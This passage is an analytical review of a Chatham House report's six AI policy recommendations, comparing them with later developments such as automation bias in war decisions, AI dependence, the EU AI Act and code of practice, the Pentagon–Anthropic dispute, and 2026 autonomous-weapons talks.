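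Erskine expects this to make war look more permissible than it is, because leaders may feel that the machine has taken over some of their responsibility, and a precise prediction may make a doubtful judgement seem settled. Bryce and Parakilas do not discuss automation bias in either of their chapters, although Missy Cummings, who also contributed to the report, had written about accountability and the design of decision aids as early as 2006, in an article that Erskine and Miller cite.

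Erskine and Miller say that the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "remains speculative", although companies have reportedly tested systems that anticipate enemy attacks, in one case with US special forces. Most of the collection is argument rather than experiment, but Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He found that they generally trusted AI, and that their trust depended partly on human oversight. That is slightly worrying, because they might be just as reassured by an overseer who checks nothing.

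Erskine and Miller also argue that language models only imitate judgement, so deferring to them would be a mistake. But the forecasting results show that the best systems, however they work, predict about as well as the best people, and an official who routinely overruled them on ordinary questions would probably do worse. Those results come from large numbers of questions with clear answers, though. A decision to go to war is rare and depends on conditional forecasts, and the enemy reacts to it, so a good score on ordinary questions is a weak reason to defer on that decision.

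Some contributors are more hopeful. Karina Vold of the University of Toronto thinks AI could help commanders narrow their options and could make up for tiredness and emotion. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, using thought experiments about the Cuban Missile Crisis and other nuclear scares, suggest that it could help leaders recognise when an adversary is acting out of fear.

The usual proposals for reducing automation bias are better interfaces and training. Erskine would teach leaders that a system's outputs are guesses from data, build in reminders of its limits and avoid designs that make it seem human. Jenny Davis, a sociologist at Vanderbilt University, wants senior officers and intelligence specialists at the centre of the decision, with enough technical training to question the system's outputs. These proposals are sensible but untested, and training will help less when a crisis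 allows less time.

Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen suggests gathering evidence through virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed of a simulated crisis, to find the point at which people stop exercising real control. He also suggests studying which interfaces best preserve their judgement. If officers stopped overriding a system when they had less than ten minutes, for example, a government would know that its procedures had to give them at least that long.

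## What did they recommend, and what has happened since?

Bryce and Parakilas begin their concluding chapter in the report by Cummings and colleagues by predicting that people and machines will work more and more closely in most fields, because this promises greater efficiency, effectiveness and safety. The challenge for policymakers, they write, "lies not in building the technology" but in setting up ways to manage and regulate it. They expect this to be hard because AI works at a speed and scale that governments generally cannot match, and because strict liability rules could stifle innovation.

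Two of their six recommendations fit this premise poorly because they are partly about building the technology. Bryce and Parakilas want governments to develop home-grown AI expertise and to help pay for humanitarian systems that companies would not find profitable. The conflict isn't serious, since a government without its own engineers would struggle to regulate the work of anyone else's, but Bryce and Parakilas do not make that argument. The other four recommendations concern public understanding, ties with private developers, codes of practice and human–machine interfaces. Later events in these areas had their own causes, so the report should not be credited or blamed for them.

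### Expertise and the danger of dependence

Bryce and Parakilas write that AI expertise "must not reside in only a small number of countries" or in narrow sections of the population. Following Roff's chapter, they worry that narrow groups will introduce bias, which they want developers to deal with at the start. They also want countries to be independent of Chinese and American expertise. For both problems they recommend education at all levels, to train engineers and to give other workers skills that AI may not be able to copy. Cummings had complained that universities were slow to respond to the shortage of engineers. Cukier doubted that more science teaching would protect jobs, because AI was advancing quickly in those subjects, and he saw a case for teaching social and caring skills.

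Education is slow, however. Cukier points out that the youngest pupils may not start work for two decades, which from 2018 means about 2038, five years after the latest date the report's outlook covers. The unsigned executive summary is more realistic because it places this recommendation "in the medium to long term", a phrase missing from the chapter, and includes advice that governments retain talent as well as develop it.

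The recommendation is also in tension with Cukier's chapter, in which he dismisses Kai-Fu Lee's forecast of economic dependence as "overly cynical". Lee made that forecast partly because he expected mass unemployment to burden populous countries. If Cukier is right and the economic balance between nations barely changes, it is less obvious why every government should spend money on independence. Bryce and Parakilas do not discuss the disagreement. In its popular version of the recommendations, Chatham House makes the tension plainer by warning of "a danger that countries could become dependent".

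Bryce and Parakilas could fairly reply that Cukier was writing about who gets rich, whereas dependence is also about who can cut off whom. A country could keep its present share of world output while running its tax office and air defences on American models and chips. It would then be vulnerable if Washington threatened to withdraw access during a trade dispute, even though its economic figures had looked fine.

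Sarah Godek, a China researcher at the Stimson Center in Washington, describes this kind of leverage in *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics?*, a collection of three short essays by Lonergan, Weymouth and Godek. The United States leads in algorithms and computing power, and China leads in data. Even China has suffered from dependence on others, because an American ban on exports of the most advanced chips slowed its work on AI models. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have tried to build "sovereign AI", meaning systems under national control, but they rely on foreign, mostly American companies to do it.

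Godek's evidence supports the worry about dependence better than it supports education as the remedy. China releases some strong models openly, so a country with good engineers can already get capable algorithms. But it still needs data centres, electricity, water and advanced chips, which education doesn't provide. France plans to build its own capabilities, but it is the world's seventh richest country, and poorer countries may not be able to do the same.

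In *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Ahmed and Chorev (2026) argue that AI will frustrate governments that seek independence, and that they should instead try to manage dependence wisely. They think the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, which also counts against Cukier's forecast, but that the leading powers will still need other countries' resources.

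A small country that makes one thing everybody needs has some bargaining power, even if it buys all its AI models abroad. The Netherlands, for example, has ASML, which makes machines for printing chips. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, notes that American AI hardware benefits from ASML's research, and that limits on the company's sales to China put pressure on the income that funds it. Giambertoni aims to serve American strategic interests, yet she calls European wariness of relying on the United States a legitimate response to "accumulated asymmetry".

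On this view, the recommendation is still useful in a weaker form. A government needs enough experts to choose between suppliers, run openly released models and notice when a contract puts it at risk.

### Humanitarian AI and public understanding

The proposal for humanitarian AI comes almost entirely from Roff's ideas on early warning and planning. Companies are unlikely to make an immediate profit from such systems, so Bryce and Parakilas ask corporations, governments and foundations to fund them on a not-for-profit basis. They also ask for research on how AI would affect particular sectors, a request the summary's writer left out.

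Roff thought charities and civil society groups might be best placed to try the technology first, because they face fewer political obstacles and less bureaucracy than the United Nations. But they depend on donors, and in 2025 the United States, long the largest humanitarian donor, closed its aid agency USAID. An aid organisation that has lost much of its income has to weigh spending on a planning algorithm against spending on food and medicine. Bryce and Parakilas do not say how much they want spent or whose budget it should come from. Their argument would be stronger with even one estimate of what faster planning saves.

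Bryce and Parakilas want education about what AI is, "and, critically, what it is not", to reach as many people as possible. This recommendation comes less clearly from a single source. The closest is Cummings, who warns about the "relative AI illiteracy" of defence companies and governments. She also complains that people mistook IBM's Watson, a computer tuned to search huge databases and produce formulaic answers, for something that had knowledge.

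The chapter and the summary differ on what AI developers should learn. According to the chapter, they need more "soft" skills, partly so that they can fit AI into larger decision-making networks. The summary instead recommends that they give much higher priority to understanding ethical and policy goals.

The European Union has tried a narrower measure, aimed at people who work with AI rather than the general public. Since February 2025, its AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to ensure that their staff know enough about it. By November 2025, the European Commission had proposed softening this requirement so that governments and the Commission would encourage such training, but companies would no longer have to provide it.

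Policy discussions may also lack the experts they need. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that defence officials led the early work on rules for military AI with little scientific advice, and that technical experts are still under-represented. They add that AI researchers often don't know their work may end up in weapons. Most of these authors are academics, several at Harvard, who are asking for a larger role for people like themselves. Even so, it is hard to see how officials could write rules about a system's failures without advice from someone who understands them.

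### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The recommendation on public and private developers follows Cummings's argument that expertise was moving to commercial firms. Bryce and Parakilas say the defence sector should find a way to "harness and utilize" commercial innovation, and that openness between institutions should help make critical systems safe and ethical. The summary includes only the second aim, so someone who read it alone would miss that the recommendation is also about procurement.

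These two purposes came into conflict in early 2026. Stephen Weymouth of Georgetown University writes in the collection by Lonergan and colleagues that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo in January requiring AI contracts to let the military use models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight.

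On 27 February the administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. This restricted the use of Anthropic's technology in defence contracts. President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out the company's products, and the administration raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to compel it to cooperate. Anthropic sued, calling the label retaliation. Meanwhile, the US military was reportedly using Claude to help generate thousands of targeting recommendations in the war with Iran.

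The Pentagon and Anthropic had the sort of working relationship that Bryce and Parakilas wanted, but they fell out over who sets the limits. Bryce and Parakilas's recommendation does not help answer that question, and Weymouth thinks no existing institution has settled it. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how a country defends itself, but a company that knows its product is unreliable has good reason to refuse some uses of it.

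The dispute also shows that governments can depend on companies as well as on other countries. Bryce and Parakilas worried about governments relying on the United States, but the US government itself had come to rely on a few firms. Cummings's fear of leased military AI was closer to what happened.

### Codes of practice and interfaces

Bryce and Parakilas call for "clear codes of practice" so that people can share widely in AI's benefits while governments manage its risks. They add that neither engineers nor policymakers can write the codes alone, a point the summary omits. Roff had already mentioned best practices and codes of conduct as possible ways to regulate decisions based on algorithms.

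They also say that regulating AI may be "fundamentally different" from regulating arms or trade, although both offer lessons. They do not name any differences or lessons, but one difference is that inspectors cannot count copies of a program the way they count missiles. Erica Lonergan of Columbia University stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian uses at least as important as its military ones, so a rule aimed at armies may also affect hospitals. Trade controls work better on chips than on software because chips have to cross a border, though smugglers get some through.

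The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, resembles what Bryce and Parakilas described. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and it covers transparency, copyright and safety. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed, but Meta refused. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so the code does little about the uses that most concerned Cummings.

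The last recommendation is that developers and regulators pay particular attention to human–machine interfaces, designing them carefully and reviewing them constantly. It draws more on Parakilas and Bryce's introduction, which describes the Tesla crash, than on any of the expert chapters. It is hard to disagree with "carefully" and "constantly", but neither word sets a standard that a regulator could check.

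Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more specific. They describe drones that can switch during a mission between needing a person's approval to attack and attacking without it. The operator must always know which mode the drone is in, and a regulator could test whether the display makes that clear. They also propose extra scrutiny for military systems that cannot work without machine learning, carry the risks this brings, and contribute to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice.

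That rule would cover target-recommending software such as Israel's. Simmons-Edler and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and some of their examples of failure are hypothetical. But one of them, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert, suggests an obvious test that a buyer could run before a war.

### Moving towards a ban on autonomous weapons

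Bryce and Parakilas discuss a ban on autonomous weapons earlier in the chapter but do not include it in their six recommendations. They write that moving towards one "could be a useful strategy for policymakers at this time", although its terms were contentious. Campaigners want a ban to keep machines from killing people, but Bryce and Parakilas give a more tactical reason. They suggest that settling whether robots may kill people might make room for public discussion of AI's other uses.

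Drawing on Cummings, Bryce and Parakilas then suggest that a ban would shrink the market but probably not stop the technology, because private companies do much of the underlying research "beyond the purview of state regulation". They also ask who other than states might buy the technology.

The doubt is only partly right. Governments routinely regulate private companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention obliges its members to police their own chemical industries. It allows chlorine for treating water but bans its use as a weapon. The dispute over Claude reversed the expected roles, since the company objected to fully autonomous weapons and the government wanted no restrictions. But Cummings is right that missile guidance software may closely resemble the software that guides a delivery drone. Commercial work would therefore keep producing most of the parts for autonomous weapons even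 under a ban on research, so a ban on use would be more realistic.

Defining the weapons is difficult too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics think the American definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that extend their own abilities beyond human expectations without human help, which excludes most weapons that exist now or will soon.

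Diplomats made some progress on autonomous weapons in 2026. On 5 September nearly 130 countries agreed a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed 15 days of treaty negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Later that month 163 countries backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject, as Stop Killer Robots reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

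The decisive meeting took place in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still called for countries to negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

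Løvold writes for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but news agencies gave much the same account of the result. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries will spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that the glass might look half empty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel, alongside Russia and the United States, among the arms producers whose opposition weakened the agreement.

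Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, without giving every country a veto, though it would not bind a government that refused to join. Bryce and Parakilas hoped that settling the question of lethal machines would free people to discuss the rest of AI. Governments have not settled it, so this tactical argument has not had a proper test. But they have still made plenty of other AI policy, including the EU's code, which suggests that the debate over lethal machines distracted governments less than Bryce and Parakilas feared.

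### What the six leave out

The recommendations omit some of the most concrete proposals in the expert chapters, including Roff's calls for open-source tools and for rules to protect refugees' fingerprint data. She quotes a refugee from Myanmar who did not know what the fingerprint scanner was for but complied because the UN's refugee agency wanted it. Parakilas and Bryce had accepted both points in their introduction, writing that the technology must be accessible and that "stringent measures" must protect personal data. They also thought balancing the two would be very difficult, which may be why neither became a recommendation, but that difficulty is also a reason to have given governments some advice.

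Cukier surveyed three ways to prepare for AI's effect on work: education, welfare reform and redistribution. Only education appears in the recommendations. The welfare reform would follow the Nordic model of "flexicurity", in which employers can hire and fire more freely while benefits do not depend on having a job. The most ambitious form of redistribution was a universal basic income, which critics called unaffordable and a disincentive to work. Another was Jerry Kaplan's idea of tax breaks for companies whose shares are widely owned. Cukier did not choose between these options, so Bryce and Parakilas had no agreed proposal to adopt. They write that managing the transition well would help society absorb the shock to the workplace, but they recommend nothing for people who lose their jobs before new schooling can help them.

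Bryce and Parakilas also make no recommendations about liability, although they describe how complicated it can be to assign responsibility for harm done by algorithms. They make none about preparing for AGI either, which they had set aside from the start.

Bryce and Parakilas call for "meaningful and measureable progress" in demystifying AI and in getting developers to talk to regulators. But they give none of their six recommendations a deadline, a budget or a measure of success, and in the one on public understanding they do not say who should provide the education. They could easily have suggested measures, such as a government surveying its officials' knowledge of AI every two years or publishing how much of its aid budget goes on humanitarian systems. Chatham House's popular version, updated in September 2020, has no dates or targets either.
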